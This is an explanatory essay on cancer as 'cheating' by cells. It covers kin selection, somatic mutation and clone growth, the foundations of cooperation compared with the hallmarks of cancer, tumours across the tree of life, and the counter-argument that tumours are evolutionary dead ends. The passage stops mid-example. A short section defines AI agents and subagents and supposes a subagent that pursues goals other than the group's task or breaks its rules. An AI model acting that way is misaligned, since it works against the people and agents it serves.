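# Cancer and cheater cells as breakdowns of multicellular cooperation, and whether rogue AI subagents are a real parallel

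## How cells in a body come to cooperate, and what a cheater is

An animal's body is a group of cells, trillions of them in a human, that lives and reproduces as a single organism. Most of these cells divide only when a tissue needs replacements, die when they are old or damaged, and do specialised work, such as carrying oxygen or lining the gut, that keeps the rest alive. Cancer starts when some cells stop behaving this way. Many biologists describe cancer as a breakdown of cooperation and call the cells responsible cheaters. Others think the word "cheater" is misleading, or look for the fault in the surrounding tissue. A similar question now comes up about groups of AI programs that split a task among themselves, where one program can go wrong at the expense of the rest.

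### Why cells cooperate at all

For most cells, membership of a body is a dead end. A neuron or a skin cell leaves no descendants that outlive the body, which looks odd if traits spread by leaving more copies of themselves. The usual explanation is kinship. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, apply a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964: a gene for a costly, helpful trait can spread when

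$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the reproduction that the helper gives up, $b$ is the extra reproduction that the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene by descent. Between full siblings $r$ is one half, so $b$ has to be more than twice $c$. The cells of an animal that grew from one fertilised egg start with the same genes, so $r$ is 1, and $b$ only has to be larger than $c$. A liver cell does not produce a new organism, but the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes.

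In humans and the common laboratory animals, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm (the germline) separate from the rest (the soma) early in life. The worm *C. elegans* sets them apart after four cell divisions, a mouse embryo after about six and a half days, and a human embryo after several weeks. From then on, however much a somatic cell multiplies, its genes reach the next generation only through the germline cells it helps to keep alive.

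This arrangement is less common than textbooks suggest. Howe and colleagues point out that *Hydra* buds off new individuals from many cells at once, many flatworms reproduce by splitting, and sponges keep cells throughout life that can become either germline or soma. Some laboratory strains of flatworm have reproduced only by splitting for decades and seem to work as well as their sexual relatives. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, a 2024 comparison across species, found no significant link between starting from a single cell every generation and having more cells or more cell types. It also found that a single-cell start tends to go with early separation of the germline, so the effect on complexity may be indirect. A single-cell start helps explain cooperation in animals like us, but it can't fully explain cooperation in animals in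 general.

### Mutation, clones and two kinds of selection

Cells that start out identical come to differ through somatic mutations, which are changes in the DNA of body cells that arise during life and do not pass to offspring. *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (Yoshida, 2026) reports that the first division of the fertilised egg adds 2.4 to 3.8 mutations per cell, and later divisions add 0.7 to 1.2. *Somatic genomics as a discovery engine for biomedicine* (Brunner, Martincorena and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical adult cell has 1,000 to 2,000 mutations and gains another 20 to 50 each year. Cells also gain mutations without dividing. According to Yoshida, neurons, which do not divide, gain about 17 a year, while colon cells gain about 44.

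A cell passes its mutations to its daughter cells, which pass them on when they divide. All the cells descended from one cell form a clone. By this definition the whole body is a clone of the fertilised egg, but biologists mostly use the word for a smaller group of cells within the body, recognisable by a mutation that the group's first cell acquired.

Most mutations don't change how a cell behaves. Some harm the cell, and its lineage dwindles. A few slightly increase the rate of division relative to death. A driver mutation is one that helps the cells carrying it outgrow their neighbours and that is found repeatedly in cancers. *Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution* reports that a typical tumour has two to eight driver mutations, among dozens or hundreds of passenger mutations, which give no such advantage.

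So the cells of one body vary, they pass on their differences, and some of those differences affect how many descendants a cell leaves, which is all that natural selection requires. Selection within the body spreads some cell lineages at the expense of others during one organism's life. Selection between organisms spreads inherited traits that lead their carriers to leave more offspring. Within a human body, selection lasts only a few decades and whatever it produces in the soma dies with the body, while selection between organisms can build on its results for millions of years.

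Selection between cells and selection between organisms often push the same way, since a mutation that cripples a cell is usually bad for both the cell's lineage and the body. Trouble comes from the occasional mutation that is good for the lineage and bad for the body. Howe and colleagues describe mutations that make the stem cells that produce sperm divide more. As a man ages, stem cells with such a mutation take over more of the testis, and a growing share of his sperm carries it. In his children, the same mutation causes developmental disorders. Because it arises in the germline rather than in somatic cells, it is also subject to selection between organisms. A child who inherits the mutation carries it in every cell, so it no longer gives some cells an advantage over others and only does harm.

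### The definition of cheating

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater a fitness advantage. For a cell, fitness means leaving more descendant cells than its neighbours do. The rules are patterns of behaviour that the genes encode, such as when to divide, when to die and how to share resources. The behaviour need not be intended or have evolved as a strategy, and a single copying error can make a cell a cheater. Some dispute whether cancer cells should be called cheaters, as worker bees that lay their own eggs are, but the definition is clear enough to use.

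A cheater cell both breaks the rules of cooperation and gains an advantage by doing so. Suppose a mutation stops a pancreatic cell from making insulin, and the cell divides no faster than before. It has stopped doing its job but gained nothing, so this is a malfunction, or at most rule-breaking, the neutral term for cases where nobody has shown an advantage. If a mutation instead leaves a cell unresponsive to the signals that stop division, and its lineage expands to the detriment of its neighbours, the cell is a cheater.

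A cell that gains an advantage without breaking a rule is not a cheater either. In developing fruit flies, vigorous cells routinely replace weaker ones, which die, and normal development requires this. Biologists call it cell competition. Howe and colleagues argue that it involves no conflict, because the outcome is good for the organism and therefore for the genes that winners and losers share.

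In practice, the advantage is the hard part to establish. Aktipis and colleagues often infer cheating from how a growth looks, such as a mass of rapidly dividing cells in a starfish relative. That is reasonable for a survey of the whole tree of life, because better measurements are rare. But cells can also multiply because something outside them drives the growth, as bacteria do in many plant galls. In those cases, a lump alone is weak evidence that the cells themselves broke a rule.

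The definition also doesn't require harm to the body, so a mutant lineage could outgrow its neighbours and clearly count as a cheater without ever making anyone ill.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose a tissue maintains 100,000 dividing cells, and one of them acquires a driver mutation. (This is about the right number for blood. *Clinical progression of clonal hematopoiesis* estimates that people are born with 50,000 to 200,000 of the stem and progenitor cells that supply it.) In each round of division, an ordinary cell leaves, on average, one dividing successor, and a mutant cell leaves 1.05. Surplus cells of both kinds drop out at random, which keeps the total at 100,000 and is the only check on the mutants.

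Jiao and Waxman (2024), in *Discrete vs. continuous dynamics in biology*, solve this kind of contest exactly. Let $a$ be the mutants' starting share, $s$ their advantage per round (here 0.05) and $x_n$ their share after $n$ rounds. Relative to ordinary cells, the mutants have multiplied by $(1+s)^n$, which gives

$$x_n = \frac{a(1+s)^n}{1-a+a(1+s)^n}$$

| Rounds of division | Mutant share of the tissue |
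|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.13% |
| 150 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 15% |
| 250 | 66% |
| 300 | 96% |

For the first hundred rounds, a doctor would struggle to notice anything. Over the next hundred and fifty, the mutants go from about one cell in 760 to two thirds of the tissue. The ratio of mutant to ordinary cells rises by 5 per cent every round, and the mutants' share levels off at the end only because few ordinary cells remain to displace. The mutants pass half of the tissue at round 236. With a 2 per cent advantage this would take about 580 rounds, and with 10 per cent about 120.

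The formula assumes a population large enough for chance to average out, which a lineage starting from a single cell is not. If each mutant cell either splits into two dividing cells or leaves none, with odds that average 1.05 dividing successors per cell, the whole lineage dies out about nine times in ten. The table describes the roughly one in ten that survive, and even those can grow faster or slower than it shows while they are small.

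Human blood is a reasonable test, because blood cells circulate and a successful clone meets few physical barriers. Fabre, de Almeida and colleagues (2022), in *The longitudinal dynamics and natural history of clonal haematopoiesis*, followed 697 mutant clones in 385 people aged 55 or over, for a median of 13 years. They fitted the same S-shaped curve to each clone and found that 92.4 per cent grew at a steady rate. The rate depended heavily on the mutation. Clones with mutations in the gene *DNMT3A* grew by about 5 per cent a year, and those with one particular mutation in *SRSF2* grew by more than 50 per cent. *Cost-Effective and Scalable Clonal Hematopoiesis Assay Provides Insight into Clonal Dynamics* also found that *DNMT3A* clones grew slowest, at 8 per cent a year.

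These are rates per year, not per division, but the same arithmetic applies. Starting from one cell in 100,000, a clone growing by 5 per cent a year would need about 170 years to reach 4 per cent of the blood. Yet Brunner and colleagues report clones above that size in more than 15 per cent of people in their seventies, and *DNMT3A* is one of the genes most often involved. The slow clones probably grew faster in the past. When Fabre and colleagues reconstructed the family trees of blood cells, they found that *DNMT3A* clones grew faster early in life and slowed in old age, by which time other mutant clones were competing with them. Assuming a constant advantage therefore describes a clone's growth fairly well over a decade or so, but poorly over a lifetime.

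How much a mutation benefits a cell therefore depends on the cell's neighbours. *Cooperation and competition in the dynamics of tissue architecture* (Csikász-Nagy, Escudero and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation of this in a sheet of 1,000 cells. Cooperating cells lost some fitness by sending and responding to signals that benefited the cells touching them. One defecting cell received the benefit without that loss. Its lineage grew quickly at first, then stalled at 40 to 50 cells because the defectors were increasingly surrounded by other defectors, which supplied no benefit. They spread further only when the simulation made cells with low fitness more likely to die. The result follows from payoffs that the modellers chose, so we can't infer from it how often real tissues work this way. It does show that a cheater's early growth rate can be a poor predictor of how far it eventually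 spreads.

### Cancer, benign tumours and metastasis

The US National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?* defines cancer as a disease in which cells both multiply without control and spread beyond where they started, so a mutant clone can fill a whole tissue without yet being a cancer. A tumour is a lump of tissue formed by cells that multiply when they shouldn't. Malignant, or cancerous, tumours invade the tissue around them, while benign tumours do not, though they can grow large and, in the brain, threaten life. In metastasis, cancer cells break away, travel through the blood or lymph and form new tumours elsewhere. Most people who die of cancer die of metastatic disease. Cancers of the blood generally form no solid tumour.

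Invasion distinguishes cancer from other abnormal growths, and doctors apply this criterion strictly. Carcinoma in situ, a patch of abnormal cells that has not yet invaded nearby tissue, is sometimes called "stage 0 cancer". The institute does not count it as cancer, although doctors usually treat it. Cheating and cancer are therefore separate categories, since the cells of a benign tumour may fit the definition of a cheater as well as those of a malignant one.

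### The terms on the AI side

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes delegating work to other agents among the things an agent may do. A subagent is an AI agent that does part of a larger task for a group of agents or for a coordinating agent. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani (2026) describes a lead agent that hands out research, debugging and building to teammates working in parallel. Copies of one model share the same weights (the parameters that training produced), but each copy works from its own context (the text it has been given or has gathered). If one subagent starts to pursue something other than the group's task, or breaks the group's rules, is it a cheater in the sense that a mutant cell can be?

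## The view that cancer is cheating on the rules of the body

The biologist Leo Buss presented an influential early version of this view in his 1987 book *The Evolution of Individuality*. Animals seldom reproduce by budding or splitting, often die of cancer and almost always set their germline apart, while plants tend to be the opposite in all three respects. According to Seger (1988), in *Evolution of individuality by Leo W. Buss*, Buss attributed these patterns and many others to conflicts during development between cell lines that have become genetically different.

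Michod and Roze (2001), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity*, studied the evolution of genes that reduce such conflict by altering development. They concluded that a group of related cells becomes an organism only if it also has adaptations that regulate conflict, because otherwise new mutants keep arising and spreading inside it. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* gives Buss and Michod some support, as it found across 129 lineages that early separation of the germline was key to greater complexity.

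Hamilton's rule shows why one mutation can be enough to put a cell lineage in conflict with the body. A mutation that drives a cancer usually arises in a somatic cell, so the eggs or sperm don't carry it. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* points out that the cancer is then unrelated to the gametes at exactly the positions in the genome that govern its growth. At those positions relatedness ($r$) falls from 1 to zero, which makes $rb$ zero, so no benefit to the germline ($b$) can make up for a loss to the tumour.

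Athena Aktipis, Carlo Maley, Amy Boddy, Aurora Nedelcu and their colleagues have developed the fullest version of the view, and they mean it literally. Aktipis, a psychologist who studies cooperation, wrote in the Scientific American article *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* that cheating is "not merely a metaphor for cancer".

The best argument for taking the cheating view literally is that most cancers end up with the same few abilities, even though nearly every one starts from the cells of one body and inherits nothing from earlier cancers. Compton, Hanlon and colleagues (2022), in *A Missing Hallmark of Cancer*, argue that this happens because each ability helps a cell leave more descendants, so selection within the body favours it every time. If mutations just broke cells at random, tumours ought to have much less in common. Some of the overlap comes from the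 definition, since doctors call a growth cancer only if it multiplies and invades. But the definition doesn't require tumours to draw in blood vessels or rebuild the ends of their chromosomes, and they do these things again and again.

Aktipis and colleagues listed five kinds of cooperation that break down in cancer, and *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) added a sixth. These six foundations of cooperation require cells to limit division, die when required, share resources, divide labour, maintain their surroundings and stay in place. Single-celled organisms already do versions of most of these. Bacteria in a biofilm, for instance, secrete a shared matrix and build channels that carry food through it. According to Maley and colleagues, the control of such behaviour by signals from the group evolved along with bodies, and cells respond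 to these signals even when doing so harms them.

### Limiting division

Most cells in an adult body are not dividing, and those that can divide generally need a chemical signal from other cells to start. The usual signal is a growth factor, a protein that nearby cells release. It binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, and the receptor switches on a protein called RAS just inside the membrane. RAS sets off a chain of enzymes that ends in the nucleus, where the cell begins to make a protein called cyclin D. Cyclin D activates two enzymes, CDK4 and CDK6, which attach phosphate groups to the protein RB. RB normally binds the factors that turn on the genes for copying DNA. Once RB carries enough phosphate groups, it releases those factors, the cell copies its DNA, and from then on it is more or less committed to dividing.

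Cancers disrupt almost every step in this chain. Normal RAS soon switches itself off by breaking down GTP, the small molecule that keeps it active. Common mutations remove that ability, so the cell behaves as if a growth factor were always present. The Jackson Laboratory's *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2026) reports close to 200 known oncogenes, genes in which an activating mutation drives division. Other cancers lose RB or p16, a protein that inhibits CDK4 and CDK6. According to Compton and colleagues, most human cancers have mutations in the RB pathway.

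Crowding also stops division. Healthy skin or gut cells in a laboratory dish multiply until they form a complete sheet and then stop, which biologists call contact inhibition. When cells touch, proteins on their surfaces link up, and enzymes inside the cells then keep a growth-promoting protein called YAP out of the nucleus. Many cancer cells have lost some part of this system, and in a dish they pile up on top of one another.

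A cell that has received every signal to divide can still halt at a checkpoint, a stage at which damage or an error blocks further progress. Healthy cells constantly make p53, a protein central to this process, and destroy it almost as fast. When DNA breaks, repair enzymes alter p53 so that the cell stops destroying it and it accumulates. It then turns on the gene for p21, a protein that blocks the enzymes acting on RB, and division pauses while the cell repairs the break. More than half of human cancers have a fault in *TP53*, the gene for p53. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who inherit only one working copy of the gene, are extremely prone to cancer. Their condition is much better evidence that p53 prevents cancer than the frequent absence of p53 from tumours, because the inherited fault exists long before any tumour.

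The last limit is on how many times a cell can divide. The ends of chromosomes, called telomeres, get slightly shorter each time a cell copies its DNA. When they become too short, the exposed ends trigger the same response as a DNA break, and the cell enters senescence, where it stays alive but does not divide again. Stem cells can partly rebuild their telomeres with an enzyme called telomerase, which most other body cells have turned off. Most cancers turn it back on.

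A mutation that lets a cell break these limits can help the cell when food is plentiful but harm it when food is short. Normal cells stop dividing when food is short, which protects them from damage, while cancer cells often keep dividing. Maley and colleagues describe experiments that combined fasting with chemotherapy drugs that kill dividing cells. Fasting protected the normal cells from the drugs by stopping their division, but left the cancer cells exposed.

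### Dying when required

If a cell can't repair its DNA, p53 can trigger apoptosis, an orderly form of cell suicide. Whether the cell dies depends on its mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of its energy. Two proteins, BAX and BAK, can open holes in the mitochondria's outer membrane, but BCL-2 and its relatives normally prevent this. When p53 accumulates, it turns on genes for PUMA and other proteins that bind BCL-2 and inhibit it. BAX and BAK then open the holes, and a protein called cytochrome c leaks into the rest of the cell.

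Leaked cytochrome c helps assemble a structure that activates caspase-9, the first in a series of protein-cutting enzymes. Caspase-9 activates caspases 3 and 7, which cut hundreds of the cell's proteins, including those that hold its skeleton together and the one that restrains a DNA-shredding enzyme. The cell shrinks and breaks into sealed fragments, which neighbouring cells or scavenging immune cells swallow. Very little spills out, so the surrounding tissue is barely inflamed.

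Detachment, like damage, can trigger a cell's death. Cells that line an organ attach to the matrix beneath them through proteins called integrins, which also pass survival signals into the cell. A cell that comes loose loses those signals, and the balance at its mitochondria shifts towards BAX and BAK, which promote cell death. This process, called anoikis, kills most detached cells before they can settle in the wrong place.

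Losing p53 disables the response to damage, and other mutations act at later steps. In most follicular lymphomas, which are cancers of antibody-producing B cells, part of one chromosome has moved so that the *BCL2* gene sits next to DNA that is highly active in B cells. The cells then make so much BCL-2 protein that they survive when they should die, so they can build up without dividing faster than their neighbours. A lineage's growth depends on births minus deaths, so a mutation that only reduces deaths can give the same kind of advantage as the 1.05 successors per round in the earlier example.

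### Sharing resources

Oxygen diffuses only a fraction of a millimetre through tissue, so cells in a large body depend on a blood supply. A feedback loop adjusts the supply to demand. In a cell with plenty of oxygen, enzymes continually destroy a protein called HIF-1α. When oxygen runs low, the protein accumulates and turns on the gene for VEGF, a signal that makes nearby blood vessels sprout towards the cells releasing it. Once oxygen returns, HIF-1α disappears and the sprouting stops.

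According to Compton and colleagues, a tumour can grow no larger than one to two cubic millimetres without its own blood vessels. Larger tumours keep producing VEGF, some because they keep outgrowing their oxygen supply. Many kidney cancers have instead lost VHL, a protein that marks HIF-1α for destruction, so they release VEGF however much oxygen they have. Only the kidney cancer cells clearly break a rule, because healthy cells also release VEGF when short of oxygen. Since every cell near a new vessel gets the extra blood, a mutant lineage gains an advantage over its neighbours only if it makes more use of that blood than they do.

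Cancer cells also tend to take up far more glucose than normal cells. A cell can break down a glucose molecule fully in its mitochondria, which yields about 30 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or stop after the first stage, glycolysis, which yields two. Many cancer cells rely heavily on glycolysis even when oxygen is plentiful, which is called the Warburg effect. Glycolysis produces less ATP per glucose molecule, but it is fast and leaves carbon compounds that a growing cell can build into new membranes and DNA. Doctors use the extra glucose uptake to find tumours with PET scans, which track a radioactive form of glucose. Compton and colleagues describe cancer cells as relying almost exclusively on glycolysis. The more recent account from The Jackson Laboratory describes hybrids that also use their mitochondria and take in lactate and amino acids from nearby cells, which fits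 better with the fact that most tumours have working mitochondria.

### Dividing labour

In differentiation, an immature cell takes on a specialised job. In the gut, stem cells sit at the bottom of small pits called crypts. Some of their daughter cells stay there as stem cells. Others move up the wall of the crypt, divide a few more times, turn into cells that absorb food or make mucus, and within days die and drop into the gut.

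Compton and colleagues compare this to a conveyor belt. Differentiation protects against cancer because a mutation in a cell that is already moving up will usually leave the body along with the cell, as the biologist John Cairns pointed out in 1975. To found a lasting clone, a lineage has to avoid being carried out. Stem cells may stop producing specialised daughters and make only more stem cells, or cells partway up may stop maturing and keep dividing where they are. The advantage can be large. A stem cell that leaves an average of one stem cell at each division keeps its line at a constant size, while one that always leaves two would have 1,024 after ten divisions if nothing else intervened.

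In the colon, the first step toward cancer is often the loss of a protein called APC. Cells at the bottom of the crypt receive a signal called Wnt, which keeps them immature by allowing the protein β-catenin to accumulate. As they move up, the signal fades and a group of proteins that includes APC destroys the β-catenin. Without APC, the level of β-catenin stays high and the cell keeps behaving like an immature cell after it moves up.

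Acute promyelocytic leukaemia provides the clearest evidence that failed differentiation can sustain a cancer and is more than a side effect. In this disease, two genes fuse, and the resulting protein stops white blood cells from maturing. A drug related to vitamin A releases the block, and the leukaemia cells mature into ordinary white cells, stop dividing and eventually die. Compton and colleagues report that combining the drug with arsenic keeps more than 90 per cent of patients free of disease for five years. They caution that differentiation therapy can work only where the route to maturity is still partly intact, and that selection in other tumours may have destroyed it.

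Failing to differentiate is separable from failing to stop dividing, even though most mature cells don't divide. Liver cells and the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas are fully specialised and can still divide. Tumours of the insulin-producing cells also show the difference, because on the way to becoming invasive they first revert to a more embryonic state and only later divide faster or die less often. By the definition used here, the reversion is rule-breaking, but nobody can call it cheating until the later gain appears.

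Compton and colleagues list genetic and microscopic evidence of disturbed differentiation for each of the 20 most common cancers, but the strength of the evidence varies a good deal. For liver cancer, they cite a mouse experiment in which turning off the gene *MYC* converted the tumour into normal liver cells. For kidney cancer, the genetic evidence is only a correlation between low levels of one protein and less mature-looking tumours.

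### Maintaining the surroundings

Cells in a tissue sit in or on an extracellular matrix, a mesh of proteins that they build themselves. Cells called fibroblasts make much of it, including collagen. A thin, dense sheet of matrix, the basement membrane, separates the lining of every organ from the blood vessels and tissue below. Cells remodel the matrix with cutting enzymes called matrix metalloproteinases. They release most of these in an inactive form, and other proteins inhibit the active ones, so in healthy tissue the cutting is brief and local. Cells also maintain the tissue by clearing away waste and dead cells.

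Tumours contain large amounts of enzymes that open holes in the basement membrane. Tumours also tend to acidify the tissue, because glycolysis produces lactic acid. Maley and colleagues cite experiments in which acidity caused cancer cells to detach and spread. Aktipis and colleagues treat both kinds of damage as cheating.

This is the weakest of the six cases. In many tumours, fibroblasts and immune cells that have no cancer mutations produce much of the cutting enzyme. Any benefit from a hole in the basement membrane is also available to every nearby cell, as with a new blood vessel. Maley and colleagues suggest that a fibroblast or a bone-building cell could gain an advantage more directly by making less matrix and using the saved resources to divide. They expect selection for this in sarcomas, the cancers that arise from such cells, but they present it as a theoretical possibility and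 cite no measurement of the saving.

### Staying in place

The sixth foundation is that cells stay close to the cells they cooperate with, which Maley and colleagues call proximity maintenance. In a sheet of lining cells, a protein called E-cadherin on each cell binds to E-cadherin on the next, and integrins anchor the sheet to the basement membrane. Blood cells circulate through the body, but they leave and enter tissues only at certain places and in response to certain signals.

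During embryonic development and in wounds, some healthy lining cells can reduce their E-cadherin, let go of their neighbours, lose their fixed shape and crawl away. Carcinomas, the cancers of lining tissues, often switch on part of the same programme. The cancer cells cross the basement membrane, enter a blood or lymph vessel, survive the journey without the anchorage that normally keeps them alive, leave the vessel in another organ and start dividing there. Each step depends on the cells having already broken some other rule, such as the rule that detached cells die.

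In 2015 Aktipis and colleagues classed invasion as damage to the surroundings and acknowledged that this only partly explained metastasis. Maley and colleagues now treat both invasion and metastasis as cheating on the requirement to stay put. They also point out a drawback of keeping cells together, which is that a body cell can't move away from a cheater as a free-living microbe can. Bodies must therefore deal with cheaters where they are. They suggest that this need drove the evolution of systems that detect and remove cheaters, including the immune system.

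Two findings help explain why cancer cells leave their tissue, even though most that enter the bloodstream die there. In a computer model that Aktipis and colleagues published in 2012, cells that consumed resources faster evolved a greater tendency to move, because they had depleted the places where they started. Aktipis's article in Scientific American also cites a study in which clusters of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times as likely to start a new tumour as single cells. Clustered cells leave their tissue but stay close to one another, so they only partly break the rule against leaving.

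### What the foundations add to the hallmarks of cancer

Most cancer biologists instead organise the same facts around the "hallmarks of cancer", abilities that human tumours acquire on the way to malignancy. Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg proposed six in 2000. *Chaperone-mediated autophagy as a regulator of hallmarks of cancer* (Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces the later versions, with two more hallmarks in 2011, further candidates in 2022 and nine hallmarks in the 2026 edition. Eight of the nine correspond to the foundations as follows.

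| Foundation of cooperation | How cancer cells break it | Matching hallmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit division | Divide without growth signals, or despite signals to stop | Sustained growth signalling; loss of growth suppressors; unlimited division |
| Die when required | Survive damage and detachment | Resisting cell death |
| Share resources | Draw in blood vessels and take up extra fuel | Access to blood vessels; altered metabolism |
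| Divide labour | Stay immature, or revert | Unlocked plasticity |
| Maintain surroundings | Digest the matrix and acidify the tissue | None |
| Stay in place | Invade and travel | Invasion and metastasis |

The ninth hallmark, avoiding destruction by the immune system, fits best under controlled death, because immune cells kill cancer cells largely by activating their caspases. The hallmarks framework also includes "enabling characteristics", such as an unstable genome and inflammation, which don't match any foundation. An unstable genome doesn't break any of the six rules by itself, but it produces more mutant cells that might break them.

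Hanahan and Weinberg based their list of hallmarks on what tumours do, whereas the foundations of multicellular cooperation start from what a body needs. The foundations therefore give a reason why the list contains these items and not others, and they can show where one might be missing. In 2015 no hallmark corresponded to division of labour, so Aktipis and colleagues proposed adding disturbed differentiation. Hanahan proposed a very similar hallmark in 2022, called "unlocking phenotypic plasticity", and by 2026 it was the ninth hallmark.

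That is a real but modest success. Pathologists had long graded tumours by how immature their cells look, so the foundations didn't reveal an unknown feature of cancer. Hanahan and Weinberg had also discussed avoidance of differentiation in 2000 but, according to Compton and colleagues, left it off their list because nobody could then separate it from insensitivity to signals that stop growth. The framework contributed a reason to count it separately.

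The empty entry in the table is a better test because the answer is not yet known. Maley and colleagues suggest that loss of upkeep may be another missing hallmark and that researchers could look for it in growths that are not yet cancerous. The 2026 hallmarks do not include it. According to Tiwari and colleagues, that edition covers a tumour's surroundings under a separate heading, the non-cancerous cells that support the tumour. If researchers failed to find cancer cells that benefit from neglecting the matrix, that would count against the idea that every foundation has its own form of cheating.

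Another risk is that the framework can be adjusted to fit any feature of cancer. Metastasis did not fit the five foundations, so a sixth was added. That addition has support independent of any view about cancer, since biologists had long regarded cells sticking together as the first step towards a body. But if a foundation were added for every hallmark that did not fit, the mapping would explain nothing.

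### Cancer-like growths across the tree of life

If cancer is a breakdown of the kinds of cooperation that all complex bodies depend on, something like it should appear wherever complex bodies evolved. Aktipis and colleagues tested this in 2015 by reviewing published reports from what they counted as seven independent origins of complex multicellularity: animals, two groups of fungi, land plants, and the green, red and brown algae. They described no systematic search. They included growths with abnormal division and differentiation even without invasion or metastasis, because few of these organisms have a basement membrane or blood vessels.

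Most of the cases came from animals. In more than 9,000 post-mortems of captive animals, 2.8 per cent of mammals, 2.2 per cent of reptiles and 1.9 per cent of birds had tumours. Fruit flies and clams get tumours that spread and kill. In some populations of the softshell clam, up to 95 per cent of animals had a leukaemia-like disease in autumn. Researchers have since found that this disease can pass from clam to clam as living cancer cells, so the figure reflects contagion as well as new cheater cells. In one study in the Philippines, 39 per cent of the massive *Porites* corals had smooth white tumours, which destroy the coral's normal structure and reduce its fertility. The review found no reports of tumours in sponges, comb jellies or acorn worms, but few people have looked for tumours in these animals.

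Outside animals, the growths look less and less like human cancer. Mutants of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* grow as a fast-spreading fluff of unspecialised threads that does not respond to growth inhibitors. Some mushroom mutants form shapeless mounds up to ten times the size of a normal fruiting body. Plants in more than 100 families develop fasciations, in which a growing tip broadens into a flattened crest. Gardeners prize cacti with these crests. Red and brown algae form disorganised lumps called calluses, which appeared in 2 to 27 per cent of brown algal cultures. In green algae, the reported cases are mutants of *Volvox*, a hollow ball of cells, in which the small swimming cells turn into reproductive ones.

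Every lineage had growths with too much division or too little death, and every lineage also had undifferentiated or disorganised ones. Failed differentiation stood out because it was universal yet missing from the hallmarks of the time, not because it was more common than uncontrolled division. But the survey picked growths for their abnormal division and differentiation, so it was almost certain to find both in all of them. It shows that such growths occur in all these lineages, which is still worth knowing, but it can't be used to rank the foundations by importance.

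The review's other comparison is no better supported. It concludes that cheating on resources and surroundings is documented only in animals and plants, and suggests that more complex bodies may be more vulnerable to it. But it also lists damage to the surroundings for the *Aspergillus* mutants and for galls in red algae. Maley and colleagues now count at least ten origins of complex multicellularity because they divide the fungi and algae more finely. Relying on the 2015 review, they still call cancer-like growths ubiquitous across these lineages.

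A larger difficulty is that most cases are isolated reports of how something looked, some of them decades old and some in dispute. Later researchers described one often-cited sea cucumber tumour as just an unusual outgrowth of the gut. Aktipis and colleagues infer cheating from lumps, but they also take disorder to imply that cells stopped doing their jobs, and large cells as a possible sign that they took more than their share. Each of these can happen without cheating. Scraping causes calluses in red algae, and a callus can often grow back into a normal alga, which suggests that its cells had not permanently lost the ability to cooperate. In the *Volvox* mutants, every cell in the colony carries the mutation, so none gains an advantage over the others.

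Aktipis and colleagues recognise the problem and list laboratory tests that could replace such inferences, including stains for dividing cells, assays of caspase activity and scans of glucose uptake. These tests can show that a cell is breaking a rule, but only one test on the list measures the advantage that makes a rule-breaker a cheater. That test grows different cells together in culture to see which take over. Among the survey's fungi, the closest evidence of such an advantage is the *Aspergillus* fluff, which overgrows neighbouring colonies, but there the competition is between colonies rather than between the cells of one body.

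## The view that cancer cells are not cheats

Some evolutionary biologists think that cancer cells cannot be called cheats, because a tumour almost never outlives the body it grew in. They accept that cancer cells divide beyond normal limits, survive when they should die and displace their neighbours, but they deny that any of this gives the cells an advantage of the kind that matters in evolution.

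### The dead-end argument

Biologists often present cancer as an example of multilevel selection, in which natural selection acts at two or more levels of organisation. On this account, selection within the body favours tumour cells, while selection between organisms works against animals that get tumours. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner objected to this account in one paragraph of a long theoretical paper, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015).

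The objection depends on reproductive value, a concept that the geneticist R. A. Fisher set out in 1930. The reproductive value of a class of individuals is its expected genetic contribution to the distant future. Classes can differ in reproductive value for reasons unrelated to their genes, as old and young animals do. Gardner calculates the overall effect of natural selection in such a population by measuring selection within each class and adding up the results, weighting each class by its reproductive value. A body cell's descendants die with the body, so body cells get a weight of zero and a tumour's growth adds nothing to the total, however fast it is.

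The biologist Charles Goodnight replied that cancer cells multiply and pass on their traits, which is all that selection requires. Goodnight thought Gardner had missed this by assigning fitness only to whole organisms. In *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner answered that the result is the same if fitness is assigned only to cells. All the reproductive value then belongs to germline cells, because only their lineages continue.

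Max Shpak and Jie Lu made a similar case in 2016. In *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2021), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha draws three claims from their work and Gardner's: cancer is not true multilevel selection, cancer cells are not cheats, and it is misleading to compare the body's defences against cancer with the enforcement of cooperation in social groups.

The claim about enforcement follows from the dead-end premise. A honeybee worker that lays her own eggs can have sons who pass on her genes, so other workers that eat those eggs are removing a competitor for places in the next generation. A tumour isn't competing for those places. A line of bees that becomes better at getting its eggs past the other workers can also pass that ability to its descendants, but whatever helps an ordinary tumour evade the immune system is lost when the patient dies. Such tumours therefore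 can't improve against the body's defences from one generation of patients to the next.

### A worked example with two levels

Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, a letter to a philosophy journal, puts the argument into an equation. In simplified notation, it is

$$\Delta = (1-\varepsilon)(B_g + W_g) + \varepsilon(B_s + W_s)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change that natural selection causes in the frequency of a mutation, and $\varepsilon$ is the soma's share of total reproductive value. $B$ stands for selection between bodies and $W$ for selection within them. The subscripts $g$ and $s$ refer to germline and somatic cells.

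Suppose there are 100 young animals, and in 50 of them a mutant lineage makes up 1 per cent of the body's cells. By the time the animals breed, the lineage has grown to 50 per cent of the cells in each affected animal. Each healthy animal leaves four offspring and each affected one leaves two, for a total of 300.

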